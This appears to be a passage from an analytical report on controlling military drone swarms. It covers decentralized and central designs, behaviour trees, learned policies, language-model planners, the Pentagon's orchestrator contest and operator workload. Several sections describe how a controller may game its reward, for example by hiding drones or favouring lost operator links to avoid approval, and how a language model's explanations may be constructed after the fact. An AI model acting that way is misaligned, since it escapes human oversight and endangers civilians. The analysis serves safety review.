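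Neither trial compared a central design with a decentralized one. Simulations give some idea of how much communication between drones helps. In one by Clark and colleagues, between 4 and 20 underwater vehicles searched an area in strips while some were lost at random. When the vehicles could communicate, neighbours had copies of a lost vehicle's findings and could take over the rest of its strip. Otherwise, its findings were lost. A group that couldn't communicate had to be roughly ten times as large as one that could to cover 80% of the area. The simulation assumed that news of a loss reached every vehicle at once, so it probably overstates the benefit of communication somewhat.

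Planning for the whole group at once can also improve results. In a flying contest between US military academies, an algorithm that never sent two drones after the same enemy did better than one that sent each drone after the enemy nearest to it. In a related simulation, Clark and colleagues' standard method used all ten defenders to catch a set of targets. A method that planned every path together needed only five, but it may be too slow to use in a real fight.

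### Which kind of failure is worse?

Critics of central control argue that one fault or intrusion can reach every drone. Scharre argues that an enemy can't cripple or hijack a whole swarm that has no central controller. He compares such a swarm to the Allied paratroopers on D-Day, after a botched airdrop scattered them across Normandy. The scattering wrecked the plan, but the small groups were almost impossible for the Germans to counter.

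The strength of this argument depends on the kind of failure. Suppose each of eight drones has a 10% chance of being shot down, independently of the others. If only one drone can plan, the group has a 10% chance of being left without a planner. If any surviving drone can take over the planning, the group is left without a planner only if all eight are shot down, which has a one in 100 million chance of happening.

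Now suppose that 10% is the chance of an enemy hijacking a drone. A hijacked planner can misdirect the whole group, so the risk under central control is still 10%. In a simple auction, however, any hijacked drone can bid very high for every job, and the others will drop those jobs because their software accepts bids without checking them. The risk is then 57%, the chance that at least one of the eight drones is hijacked. Designers can add checks on the bids, and a central planner is also vulnerable to false reports. Still, decentralization protects a group much better against the loss of drones than against false information from hijacked ones.

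Decentralization offers even less protection when the drones share a flaw. Grosvenor and colleagues cite experience with digital controls in nuclear plants, where the main worry about simultaneous failures is a software fault present in every identical copy. The usual defence is to use different designs. Eight drones with the same image software may all mistake the same bus for a troop carrier, whether or not they have a central controller. An intruder who alters that software before technicians install it also compromises all eight.

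A decentralized swarm can have an off switch, despite the opposite complaint that it has none. An operator can broadcast a recall to the whole group, but all eight drones have to receive it. If each drone independently has a 10% chance of missing the message, there is again a 57% chance that at least one misses it, though usually only one or two will. Under central control, the operator has to reach only the planner. If that link also fails 10% of the time, there is a 10% chance that all eight drones carry on. On average, 0.8 drones miss the recall in either case, but under central control failures are less common and involve many more drones at once.

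Self-healing can make a partial recall worse. If six drones receive the recall message and go home, the other two may treat them as lost and take over their jobs, unless the designers have planned for this. Jamming could also block all eight receivers at once. The averages would then mean little, and the outcome would depend on what the drones do without contact. CODE's aircraft continued their mission, but engineers could program a central or decentralized group to turn back instead.

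The complaint that no single place holds the decision in a decentralized group is harder to answer. After an attack, investigators could use a central planner's log to find out why drone five went for a particular truck. In an auction, drone five went because seven others bid less, and the records of those bids are spread over aircraft that may have exploded in the attack. The drones could copy their records to the operator while the link lasts. With purely emergent coordination, the drones just react to one another, so there may be no messages to copy. That seems a good reason for an armed group not to choose targets this way, even if it works well for keeping formation.

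### Mixed designs

Few real systems fit just one of Scharre's models. Perdix combined a leaderless swarm with fixed plays that a human called. CODE put a human supervisor over aircraft that could replan among themselves. Grosvenor and colleagues simulated teams of up to 200 aircraft organized in a hierarchy that a human can override. UNIDIR expected such mixtures to be the norm and gave the example of a human who picks a target and authorizes the attack, while the drones compare distance and payload to determine which of them carries it out.

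A group can also switch between central and decentralized control during a mission. Scharre thinks the best swarm would use radio capacity when it was available and fall back on decentralized decisions when it wasn't. This makes engineering sense, but the group may start making its own decisions just as the operator's screen stops updating. An order that needed to reach only one planner a minute earlier would then have to reach every drone.

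## Scripts, learned policies and language models as planners

The allocation methods described earlier start from a list of jobs. In a group controller, the *planner* writes that list and revises it when a truck turns round or the enemy shoots down the relay. Engineers can write out the planner's behaviour in advance, train it by trial and error, or have a language model draw up a plan from the order. These approaches differ greatly in how much they leave to the software, although an observer at the bridge might see all of them send the same drone at the same truck.

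### Behaviour trees

A *behaviour tree* is a script with branches. Game developers used such trees to control computer-run characters, and roboticists adopted them. A small one for the bridge mission might look like this:

```
Fallback: use the first branch that works
|
|-- 1. Go home
|      - Is it past 06:00, or has the operator recalled the group?
|      - Fly to base
|
|-- 2. Attack
|      - Is there a vehicle on the bridge?
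|      - Does the image software label it military?
|      - Is the area around it clear of civilians?
|      - Has the operator approved this target?
|      - Send the armed drone with the fullest battery
|
|-- 3. Watch the bridge
```

Several times a second, the program starts at the top and works down. The *fallback* at the top tries the branches in order and stops at the first one that succeeds or is still under way. "Go home" and "Attack" are *sequences*, so the program runs their steps in order and gives up on the branch at the first step that fails.

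Suppose a truck drives onto the bridge at 04:20. It isn't yet 06:00 and nobody has recalled the group, so "Go home" fails and the program tries "Attack". The first two checks pass because there is a vehicle and the image software labels it military. The third fails because a cyclist is riding beside it, so the group keeps watching. If the cyclist gets clear in time and the operator approves, the program sends an armed drone.

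An engineer can check this tree completely because its six yes-or-no conditions, counting the deadline and the recall separately, make 64 combinations. The group goes home in 48 of them, watches in 15 and attacks in one.

A node-by-node check must also cover what happens when each step fails, and this tree has a bug there. Suppose that at 06:05 jamming blocks satellite navigation and "Fly to base" reports a failure. The whole "Go home" branch then fails, so the program moves on to "Attack". If the operator approved a truck at 05:58 and it is now on the bridge, the group attacks it after the deadline. The same can happen after a recall. Repeating both checks inside "Attack" fixes this.

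The diagram also doesn't show whether the software rechecks the conditions while the armed drone is on its way. Some behaviour-tree software does, and some only resumes the step already in progress. In the second case, the software won't stop the attack if a cyclist rides onto the bridge after the drone has left.

A tree leaves the software little to do except read the images. Its author has already decided that "using the bridge" means being on it, so a truck waiting 400 metres away is safe. But the group can handle only what the author foresaw. If enemy engineers lay a pontoon bridge just downstream, the drones will keep watching the old one.

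### Policies learned by trial and error

In *reinforcement learning*, a program controls simulated drones, receives a numerical reward for the results and adjusts itself to increase that reward. After many simulated missions, this produces a *policy*, a function that takes in what the drones observe and outputs their next actions. The policy is usually a neural network with thousands or millions of internal numbers. The tactics develop through training without anyone writing them. For example, the drones might keep the relay behind a hill, or send a camera drone ahead to draw fire, because runs with that behaviour scored better.

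The reward that designers write may not match the order. Suppose a superior wants to keep military vehicles from using a bridge, and the designers give 10 points for each vehicle destroyed on it and subtract points for lost drones and civilian harm. If a column spots the drones and turns back, the superior gets the intended result, but the policy earns no points. Training could therefore favour hiding the drones until the vehicles are on the bridge.

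A careful officer might predict this from the reward, but would be unlikely to find it in the finished policy, where no single number represents hiding. The reward is also not used after training. An engineer can raise the harm weight in an allocation formula and run the calculation again, but a policy has to be retrained, which may change other behaviour as well.

Engineers have to check a learned policy by running it through simulated missions that it didn't train on and counting what goes wrong. Rare errors take many runs to find. A policy that attacks an ambulance in one of every 1,000 missions, on average, has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 missions without attacking one. Engineers also have to choose carefully what to count, because the number of successful missions alone wouldn't reveal a rise in collisions.

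Even a long test without failures provides little evidence about conditions the simulator left out. Grosvenor and colleagues note that an image system trained on summer pictures can behave differently once the leaves change colour. They argue that a learned program's own confidence is a poor safeguard because the program can be confidently wrong about conditions that were not in its training. They add an independent guard that can block the program's actions before they are carried out.

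A policy could settle almost every open question in the bridge order without anyone being able to read its answers.

### Language models that write the plan

A planner built on a language model takes the operator's typed or spoken order, drafts a plan and turns it into machine-readable tasks, such as "drone 3, camera, north end, 04:00 to 06:00". Ordinary software then validates the tasks, for example by checking that drone 3 has a camera and enough battery. The autopilots carry out the tasks, and the model revises the plan as reports come back.

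A human can read this plan before any drone takes off, which is an advantage over a learned policy. The reasons behind the plan are harder to determine. A language model will produce an explanation on request, but Grosvenor and colleagues, drawing on an argument by the AlphaGo researcher Thore Graepel, warn that the explanation may be constructed afterwards and not reflect how the model reached its answer.

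In a simulated search for fires and other incidents by Sautenkov and colleagues, 95.7% of 255 missions succeeded. Their system shows how much ordinary software a language-model planner may need around it. The model writes short programs, which run in a sandbox. Its instructions distinguish objects, such as houses, from areas, such as a lake, because a drone sent to one point in the middle of a lake won't survey the whole lake. If the model places objects in an evenly spaced row, the software rejects the answer as made up. The operator sees the remaining places on a map before the drones leave. During the flight, a much smaller model scores a camera frame every 16 metres on a yes-or-no question, such as whether flames are visible, and reports the frames that score above a threshold.

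When fixed code calculated the routes, the choice of language model mattered little. In 45 missions each, models from Google, OpenAI and Alibaba led the drones to the incident 41, 44 and 42 times, respectively.

The success rate overstates how reliable the individual reports were, though, because a mission counted as a success if at least one reported frame showed the incident, and a typical mission produced 37 reported frames. In the house-fire missions, only about two thirds of the reported frames were counted as showing the fire. Some of the rest may have caught its edge, since a frame counted only if it contained the fire's centre. A search team can sort through the frames with some inconvenience, but an armed drone that acted on every report would need all of them to be right.

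The simulation left out wind and batteries, and every map contained an incident that Sautenkov and colleagues had pasted into an aerial image. The results therefore don't show what the drones would report over a village where nothing was burning. The researchers also chose the thresholds on the same maps they used for the test. The simulation had no enemy that would hide or put out decoys. No human operators took part, so nobody knows whether one would notice that the map was missing a house.

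Grosvenor and colleagues restrict the language model much more tightly in GURU, a system built by their company, MSBAI. The model translates what the human wants into a fixed internal format, with types and units, and helps people review the evidence, but it makes no consequential decisions. In a hierarchy of narrower learned programs below it, one layer plans, another turns plans into bounded actions and a third carries them out. A rules engine can veto any consequential action, and a validated calculation, such as a physics solver or a collision-avoidance algorithm, is the final authority. The human sets the constraints, approves consequential actions and can override the system.

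The strongest evidence for this arrangement comes from aerodynamics and space operations. In one test on unfamiliar aircraft shapes, it raised the share of airflow simulations that reached a stable answer from under 1% to 74%. GURU coordinated teams of 200 simulated aircraft, so those results don't show how it would perform in real combat.

The design would be hard to apply to the bridge case. A physics calculation can determine whether two drones will collide, but not whether a pickup with two soldiers in the back is a military vehicle. No validated reference exists to settle that question, so the answer depends on somebody's judgement.

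### The Pentagon's orchestrator challenge

An *orchestrator* is a group controller that accepts orders in ordinary language and turns them into commands for vehicles of different types. On 13 January 2026, the Pentagon offered up to $100 million in prizes for prototypes. The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) names three sponsors: the unit itself, which buys technology from commercial firms; the Navy; and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which belongs to Special Operations Command. DAWG's director, Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, wanted people to give orders as they already do, by stating effects, constraints, timing and priorities in plain language instead of clicking through menus. He also called the human "the ethical decision maker", who must always understand what the system is doing and why.

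Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* quotes sample orders from the guidance to companies. One is for craft 1 to 5 to take up a diagonal formation, which leaves the software little to work out. Another is for them to hold position and save battery "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo", so the software has to recognise a threat and presumably respond to it.

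The orchestrator also had to cope with broken links and might eventually have to run without the cloud. It had to show operators realistically what they could still reach, to prevent "false assumptions of control". According to NextGenDefense, entrants had to supply only software, make it work with existing vehicles, and keep the drones within constraints the operator set.

Companies had until 25 January to apply and, if selected, had to be ready for testing within 10 days. Companies that failed a round could not enter the next, and none could join late. Those that succeeded could move straight to follow-on contracts. Manson's *SpaceX to compete in Pentagon contest for autonomous drone tech* describes five phases over six months, starting with software alone and moving on to real vehicles. Later phases cover "target-related awareness and sharing" and finally "launch to termination", which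 appears to mean the whole mission. By then, technology that began as a way of giving orders would also be used in much of the attack.

Accounts of such a system can easily blur who decided what, as happened with a Pentagon test five days before the launch. Breaking Defense describes a video of the test in which a leader drone and three attack drones hit three simulated tanks almost at once. The narrator says the leader drone identifies what to hit, but Auterion, which supplied the software, told Breaking Defense that a human had designated the targets and left the details to the software.

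The six months had long passed by November. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports a 19 November announcement that the programme had advanced. The announcement contained no winners' names or test results, but included a promise to publish results once the challenge was complete.

Such groups would likely belong to the planned Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026. It would bring the US military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and wants the command to begin operating by 1 October. Creating such a command requires legislation from Congress.

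### What the AI companies offered

Most public information about the entrants comes from anonymous sources who spoke to Bloomberg. Manson reports that SpaceX and its AI subsidiary xAI were competing and expected to work on the entire project. Singh's Reuters story says the news agency could not independently verify that the two were taking part. Their owner, Elon Musk, signed an open letter against autonomous weapons in 2015 and has argued for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons that operate beyond meaningful human control.

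OpenAI's reported role was much narrower. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026), its technology would only translate commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have authority over targets. Applied Intuition, which makes autonomous vehicles, submitted one of the two winning bids that involved OpenAI. An OpenAI spokesperson told Manson that the bids included its open-source technology and that it would ensure any use followed its policies. Enforcing those policies may be hard, since others can generally run and modify open-source software themselves.

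*Anthropic made pitch in $100 million autonomous drone swarm contest* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by ThePrint, describes Anthropic's proposal to use its Claude model to translate a commander's intent and coordinate a fleet of drones. The proposal excluded autonomous targeting and weapons decisions. The Pentagon did not select Anthropic, for reasons Bloomberg couldn't establish. At the time, the two were in a dispute over the company's refusal to support fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic reportedly didn't think the project crossed that line, because a human could still monitor and stop the system. However, coordinating a fleet goes beyond translation and is mission-level autonomy, even if a human picks every target.

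Google won a place and then withdrew on 11 February. UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*, another reprint of Bloomberg's reporting, cites internal records showing that the decision followed an ethics review. Google officially told the government that it lacked "resourcing". A spokesperson later told Bloomberg that the company had decided to focus on work where its models were most effective, but didn't address questions about the review.

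Some defence officials had doubts too. Several people told Manson that generative AI should only translate, not control how the drones behave. They worried about software turning a spoken order into operational decisions with no human in between.

### Scout AI's account of Fury

Scout AI's Fury gives an idea of what a complete orchestrator might do, although the available description comes from the company. Flaherty reports in *Swarm control* that Fury ran a ground vehicle and several drones on real hardware from a plain-language objective. Its model takes in video and text and outputs instructions for robots. Fury reads each vehicle's documentation, then writes instructions in the format the vehicle's existing software accepts, so nobody has to modify the autopilot.

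Fury builds a plan and submits it for approval, then assigns the tasks, tracks progress and adjusts the plan as the situation changes. When one drone finds the target vehicle, Fury redirects the others and arranges the next actions by itself. NextGenDefense describes a company video of a search-and-destroy mission in which ground vehicles moved into hiding and launched drones. One drone attacked the target while another kept watch and produced a report.

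The only approval Flaherty describes comes before the mission starts, when the group hasn't found the target yet. A human supervises after that, but it isn't clear whether the attack needs separate approval. The demonstration shows that the chain from sentence to attack can work, but Flaherty doesn't give the number of trials or the failure rate, so we can't tell how often it works.

### Can software only translate an order?

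Keeping a language model to translation works for some orders. "Form a diagonal line" has one meaning once someone has fixed the spacing and the angle. The bridge order is different, because the software has to replace each phrase with something definite:

| Phrase in the order | One faithful version | Another faithful version |
|---|---|---|
| "military vehicles" | tanks, armoured carriers and army trucks | any vehicle carrying soldiers |
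| "using the bridge" | on the bridge | on the bridge or queuing for it |
| "stop" | destroy every vehicle | disable the first so that it blocks the road |

These choices give eight versions of the same order. The pickup with two soldiers, waiting 400 metres short of the bridge, is a possible target in two and safe in the other six. All eight would pass a validator that checks the format, the times and the boundary on the map, so if a language model picks the version, its choice determines whether the pickup can be targeted.

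The model could instead pass the phrases on unchanged, but then the group controller has to define them. OpenAI's reported restriction would keep its own technology out of targeting, but it wouldn't by itself ensure that a human decides what counts as a military vehicle. Another company's software might make that decision.

There is still a good argument that a validated and logged translation can add no discretion. Suppose the model can only fill in a fixed form, and every entry must come from the order, a default the commander approved beforehand, or the operator's answer to a question. If an entry is missing, the group doesn't launch. The operator reads and approves the completed form, and a log records each entry's source. The model has then decided nothing about the pickup. Military staffs work in much the same way, since an officer who drafts an order for the commander to sign is not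 considered to be in command.

The argument seems right for a system that is actually built this way, but it depends mostly on the rule that software may never fill a gap by itself. Validation can't determine which of the eight versions to use, and a log only lets investigators see afterwards which one the software chose.

The rule also makes more work for the operator. The bridge order left 18 questions open, and answering even half of them would be much like using the menus that Donovan wanted to get rid of. Defaults reduce the number of questions, but a definition that suits one bridge may be wrong for the next, where off-duty soldiers drive to market. Approval helps only if the operator notices the word "queuing" on the form.

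The claim that the model only translates orders is harder to defend when it has to replan. Suppose that at 04:50 a truck breaks down on the bridge and the vehicles behind it turn towards a ford inside the marked area. If the link works, the model can fill in a new form and the operator can approve it. If the link is down, the group can keep to the old form and let the vehicles cross the river, or the model can infer from the old order that the superior would want them stopped at the ford too. That inference might be sensible, but it goes beyond translating the order.

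Engineers could test a translator by giving the same order to it many times, or to several models, and comparing the resulting tasks. If the pickup is a target in some versions but not in others, the order didn't specify whether to target it, and the software filled the gap. Agreement between versions would be weaker evidence that the order was clear, because every run might fill the same gap in the same way.

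## Control of sensing, jamming and radio relay in mixed groups

Even if a human has defined "military vehicle" perfectly, a group can attack only the vehicles it finds, and only with drones it can still contact. At the bridge, finding vehicles and staying in contact depend on the two camera drones, the jammer and the relay. These four drones are unarmed, but their actions can determine whom the armed drones attack.

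### Cameras, jammer and relay at the bridge

Suppose the group controller points both cameras at the northern approach because it expects most of the traffic there. An army truck that arrives from the south at 04:30 crosses unharmed because the calculation that assigns targets never includes it. The pickup waiting in the northern queue becomes a possible target, although nobody compared the two vehicles and chose it.

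Where the cameras point also affects the protection of civilians. In the behaviour tree described earlier, the group could attack only if the area around the vehicle was clear. If the camera is zoomed in on a truck, a cyclist coming up behind it is outside the picture, and software that checks only the picture will report a clear area. The operator sees the same picture when deciding whether to approve the attack, so human approval is a weaker safeguard when the controller also chooses what to film.

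Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Swarms in the Loop*, simulated two drones and a ground vehicle defending a coast against an intruding drone. Radar and radio sensors both had to detect an object, a camera had to confirm it within three seconds, and a human had to authorise the response. The safeguards worked in all 60 runs that tested them with conflicting, outdated or unauthorised evidence. But the software could confirm a threat only where the camera could see it, which Borghoff and colleagues call a result about sensor placement as much as software. The human could refuse to act on a confirmed threat but could not authorise a response to one the camera had missed.

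The timing of the jamming can change how many people the group attacks. If an armed drone destroys the first truck in a column, the drivers further back may hear about it by radio and turn round, which is all the bridge order requires. If the jammer is already on, they may keep coming, and the group will attack them too. Jamming can also cut civilian links, so that an ambulance crew loses contact with its dispatcher, or a family drives onto the bridge because a phone warning never arrived. If the jamming interferes with the group's own radios, an armed drone may miss a recall.

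The relay's position determines which drones can receive new orders. Suppose two armed drones wait at each end of the bridge, and hills prevent the relay from serving both ends at once. When the relay moves north, the southern pair have only their last instructions, and the controller can order new attacks only in the north. The relay's position may also determine whether the operator can see what is happening and stop it.

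### How to score a look or a link

A controller can allocate cameras and relays by score, much as it allocates weapons. For a camera, the score is often how much a look is expected to reduce uncertainty. *Coverage* is the share of the area that the sensors have seen, or seen recently. *Connectivity* means that any two members of the group can exchange messages, directly or through other members.

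Uncertainty about a yes-or-no question can be measured in bits. If the probability of "yes" is $p$, the uncertainty is:

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The entropy of a yes-or-no question is zero if the answer is certain and reaches its maximum of one bit at 50%. Suppose a camera drone has time either to look again at a vehicle on a bridge, which the image software rates as 90% likely to be military, or to check a side road with a 50% chance of containing another vehicle. If one look would settle either question, looking at the bridge again gains 0.47 bits and checking the side road gains 1 bit. A controller that maximises information gain therefore checks the side road, although one in ten vehicles with a 90% rating is civilian.

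Designers can instead score a look by how much it improves the decision that follows. Suppose attacking a military vehicle scores 10 and attacking a civilian one by mistake scores −$c$. Attacking the vehicle on the bridge without another look then scores 9 − 0.1$c$ on average. A second look would prevent the possible mistake, so it adds 0.1$c$. The side road offers a 50% chance of finding another vehicle. If we assume that vehicle would also get a 90% rating, checking the road adds half of 9 − 0.1$c$. The second look is better only if $c$ is above 30. If $c$ is 20, the camera checks the side road and the group attacks the vehicle on the bridge without a second look. The weight on civilian harm therefore affects how carefully the group identifies its targets, as well as which ones it attacks.

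Connectivity can be a hard requirement. In a simulation in *Dispersive Tree Agreements for Multi-Robot Coordination* (2026), four robots had to reach separate targets while staying connected, and each link needed a clear line of sight. Some robots reached their targets and then left to relay messages for the others, although the method had no special mechanism for this. Leaving did no harm because the robots only had to reach their targets, but a camera drone that left its position at the bridge would stop watching the road.

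*DORA* (Diller, Cladera et al., 2026) lets drones lose contact and then choose between searching further and flying off to share what they have found. Each drone's software estimates how much information a teammate or the base is missing, on a scale from 0 to 1, and breaks off the search when the estimate reaches a threshold. The threshold can range from 0, where sharing always comes first, to 1, where searching always does.

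In the simulations, a drone might see a car but need a teammate to judge whether it was a target. With two drones in a business park, the new method took an average of 184 seconds to get a sighting to a teammate that could judge it, compared with 731 seconds when the drones shared on a timer. With three drones, the times were 101 and 147 seconds. With two drones on a sparse farm, the new method was slightly slower, at 208 seconds against 202. The benefit evidently depends a lot on the place and the size of the team.

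The method also needs someone to decide what each recipient should be told about. For reports to the base, Diller and colleagues set weights of 0.7 for cars, 0.3 for stretches of road and zero for buildings. A drone would therefore never break off its search just to tell the base about buildings, however many it found. This was harmless in a test, but an operator with armed drones would want to know about buildings beside the target.

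A further test used one real drone and a base station, with simulated detections of cars. Each additional car raised the estimate of what the base was missing by less than the one before. The drone detected its last simulated car after 333 seconds and kept searching, so the base did not learn of it until the mission ended at 579 seconds.

### When the controller manages the operator's link

If the base is the operator's station, the threshold also determines how out of date the operator's map can become. Even a group without a relay drone has this problem. *Communication-Aware UAV Spatio-Temporal Relay Cooperation and Planning in Complex Urban Environments* (2026) explains that a drone's connection depends on its route and that losing the command link can put the flight at risk. A program that chooses routes therefore affects whether a human can intervene.

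A controller can cut the operator off by maximising a score that looks reasonable. Suppose the relay at the bridge can hover in one of two places. From the first it reaches all seven other drones but not the operator, for seven contacts. From the second it reaches the operator and five drones, for six. A controller that maximises contacts chooses the first place, because it counts the operator as one contact, the same as each drone.

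Designers could count the operator as three contacts, and the second place would then score higher, eight to seven. But if trees later blocked two of those five drones, its score would fall to six and the relay would move away from the operator again. A hard rule that the relay must always reach the operator would prevent this, but it would leave some drones out of contact. Enemy jamming could still break the link, but the controller would no longer move the relay out of the operator's reach to get a better score.

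A learned controller could create a more serious problem. *Communication-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Cooperative UAV Deployment* (2026) trains relay drones by trial and error to reposition themselves around moving users on the ground. Suppose engineers trained an armed group this way, under rules that required an operator to approve each attack while the link worked but allowed some attacks without approval when it was down. If the reward counted destroyed vehicles, simulated missions without a link could score higher because operators sometimes refuse or answer too late. Training would then favour routes and relay positions that lost the link, even if nobody intended this.

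The 2012 version of the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons contains a rule that would remove much of this incentive. If an uncrewed platform with semi-autonomous weapons loses contact, it must not attack targets that an authorised operator hadn't already selected. Some incentive would remain, because an operator can withdraw an approval only while the link works. Designers could remove that too by making the group suspend approved attacks when it loses contact, but an enemy could then stop those attacks by jamming.

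### StormShroud and launched effects

Militaries are already buying drones for these support roles. The Royal Air Force (RAF) brought StormShroud, a small drone with a radar jammer, into service in May 2025, and FlightGlobal puts the initial order at 24. According to the RAF's *StormShroud arrival marks the future of UK Air Combat Power*, it is meant to protect Typhoon and F-35B pilots by blinding enemy radars. The jamming can therefore affect which routes are safe for crewed aircraft, and so which targets they can reach.

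StormShroud's payload makes some jamming decisions automatically. According to Shephard Media's *StormShroud enters service with UK RAF to suppress enemy air defences*, it evaluates the threats it detects and chooses the most relevant countermeasure. Coordination of the group seems much less advanced. The RAF's *StormShroud Takes Flight* reports that a squadron flew several of the drones together in December 2025, but that work on "advanced autonomy" had only begun. StormShroud is good evidence that software chooses how to jam, but not that a group controller chooses where and when several drones jam.

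The US Army's *launched effects* are drones that aircraft or ground vehicles release to scout, jam or attack. *Seeing Further, Striking Deeper* (Ballew, 2026) describes an experiment in California in which two of these drones used infrared sensors to find and identify a threat, then reported it, and a third struck it. The Army wants such drones to work together as a "wolfpack" and plans to field some of them as early as the 2027 fiscal year. Ballew doesn't explain whether soldiers or software chose where the two scouts looked, although that choice limited what the third drone could be sent to attack.

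A test by two defence companies, L3Harris and Shield AI, went further in automating the link between sensing and movement. According to L3Harris (2026), drones detected and analysed electromagnetic threats, and software then rerouted the drones that followed through a safe zone without human input. The company did not report the number of runs or an error rate. The test shows that one drone's readings can redirect others, but not how often the software would route them into a threat it had missed.

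### A gap in the definitions

*Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) points out that most definitions of autonomous weapons depend on whether the system selects and engages targets. A controller that only places cameras, jammers and relays does neither, at least directly.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It does not apply to unarmed platforms, which seems to exclude the cameras and the relay in the group of eight drones. The jammer may count as a weapon, but autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment don't need the senior review. The armed drones don't need it either if a human selects every target.

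All eight drones could therefore avoid the senior review, even if software chose what the human saw and whether the human stayed in contact. The armed drones would still need realistic testing and a design that allowed "appropriate levels of human judgment". A strict reviewer might treat the controller as part of the weapon, but the directive doesn't clearly require this. Its exemptions may also change. According to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, President Trump ordered the Pentagon in June 2026 to update the directive within 90 days and remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment".

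A reasonable objection is that there is no gap to close, because machines have done such support work for years without much trouble. The 2012 directive already allowed autonomous weapons to carry out some forms of electronic attack against equipment. Lauren Barnes of L3Harris (2026) calls electronic warfare "uniquely suited for autonomy" because speed and scale are decisive. A human who had to approve each change of jamming technique would often act too late. And if every program that influenced an attack counted as a weapon, even weather-forecasting software would need legal review.

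That seems right for most support functions, but the experience comes largely from devices that do one narrow job. StormShroud's payload selects how to jam, but it doesn't control where a camera points or whether an operator stays connected. A group controller can control all of these and assign weapons too. The apparent lack of trouble is also weaker evidence than it seems. If a cyclist died because the camera had zoomed in too far, investigators might well record a misidentified target and never ask what had controlled the camera.

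Reviewers could identify which support decisions software can safely make by changing one decision in a simulation and keeping everything else the same. If moving the relay drone 50 metres changes neither whom the group attacks nor whether the operator can stop it, software can safely make that decision. If a second look at the target would have prevented an attack, the decision to send the camera drone elsewhere belongs in the weapons review, even though that drone is unarmed.

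## How many drones one person can supervise

An operator can catch a group controller's mistakes only if there is time to look for them. Because that time is limited, engineers estimate *fan-out*, the number of vehicles one operator can supervise effectively.

### The fan-out formula

The usual formula divides the time a vehicle can be left alone, its *neglect time*, by the time an operator needs to attend to it, the *interaction time*, and adds one:

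$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{\text{neglect time}}{\text{interaction time}} + 1$$

Suppose a drone can fly by itself for 300 seconds before its performance drops too far, and the operator then needs 30 seconds to correct it. During those 300 seconds the operator can attend to ten other drones, so fan-out is 11.

This formula assumes the operator turns to each drone the moment it needs help. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) corrects it by adding waiting time to the interaction time. If each drone waits 30 seconds and then takes 30 seconds of attention, fan-out falls to 300/60 + 1, or 6. A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another one or hasn't noticed the problem.

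In a study by Cummings and Mitchell, failing to notice events caused more delay than being busy did. The 12 participants, mostly officers or officer cadets, each supervised four simulated aircraft that were attacking air defences. The aircraft flew themselves, and the operators changed the plan when something unexpected happened. Waiting because the operator was busy averaged 35 seconds, while waiting because the operator had not noticed the event averaged 264 seconds. The participants used a workstation with four screens and had only four aircraft to supervise, so a shortage of screens is unlikely to explain the delays.

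Including the waits cut the predicted fan-out by between 36% and 67%, depending on which of four versions of the software people used. Only three people used each version, so the exact percentages are unreliable. The worst version highlighted upcoming busy periods and recommended schedule changes. Its users became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they missed aircraft in trouble.

Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, argues that the older formulas still overestimate fan-out, the number of robots one person can supervise, partly because "neglect time" combines how long a robot can manage alone with how long a human chooses to leave it. In three experiments, a model that separated the two predicted fan-out more accurately.

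### Counting decisions instead of drones

When robots work independently, the operator's effort grows in proportion to their number. It can grow faster if the operator has to coordinate them. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of two vehicles pushing a box by its corners. The operator has to keep switching between them to hold the box straight.

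A group controller takes over the work of coordinating the drones. An operator who tells it to search a village gives one order, whether it sends eight drones or 80. The fan-out formula then counts groups instead of individual drones. If a group can run for 300 seconds before it needs 30 seconds of attention, the formula gives 11 groups. Those groups can be any size, so the result is little help in estimating how many drones one person can supervise. The operator now spends time on the decisions that the controller passes up.

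Suppose a controller proposes 40 attacks an hour, and the operator needs two minutes to judge each one by looking at the vehicle, checking what is around it and comparing it with the order. Judging all 40 takes 80 minutes. If the proposals arrive evenly, one comes every 90 seconds, and each waits 30 seconds longer than the one before. The fortieth waits nearly 20 minutes, by which time the vehicle has probably gone.

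It is too generous to assume that an operator can spend all 60 minutes of an hour on judgement. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance dropped significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. At that limit, one operator has 42 minutes an hour for judgement, enough for 21 attacks at two minutes each. Two operators sharing the 40 proposals would each be busy 67% of the time, just under the limit.

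The number of drones isn't part of this calculation, though it matters indirectly because more cameras will usually find more vehicles to propose as targets. But a hundred drones that together propose three attacks an hour are much easier to supervise properly than eight that propose 40.

### DARPA's OFFSET programme

The best field evidence comes from OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a DARPA programme that began in 2017. DARPA's *OFFSET Swarm Systems Integrators Demonstrate Tactics to Conduct Urban Raid* (2020) describes the aim as enabling small infantry units to use swarms of up to 250 air and ground robots in cities, where buildings hide dangers and obstruct movement and radio. Northrop Grumman and Raytheon BBN each led a team that built a complete system. Their operators chose "tactics", such as surveying a building, and software turned each tactic into instructions for individual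 vehicles.

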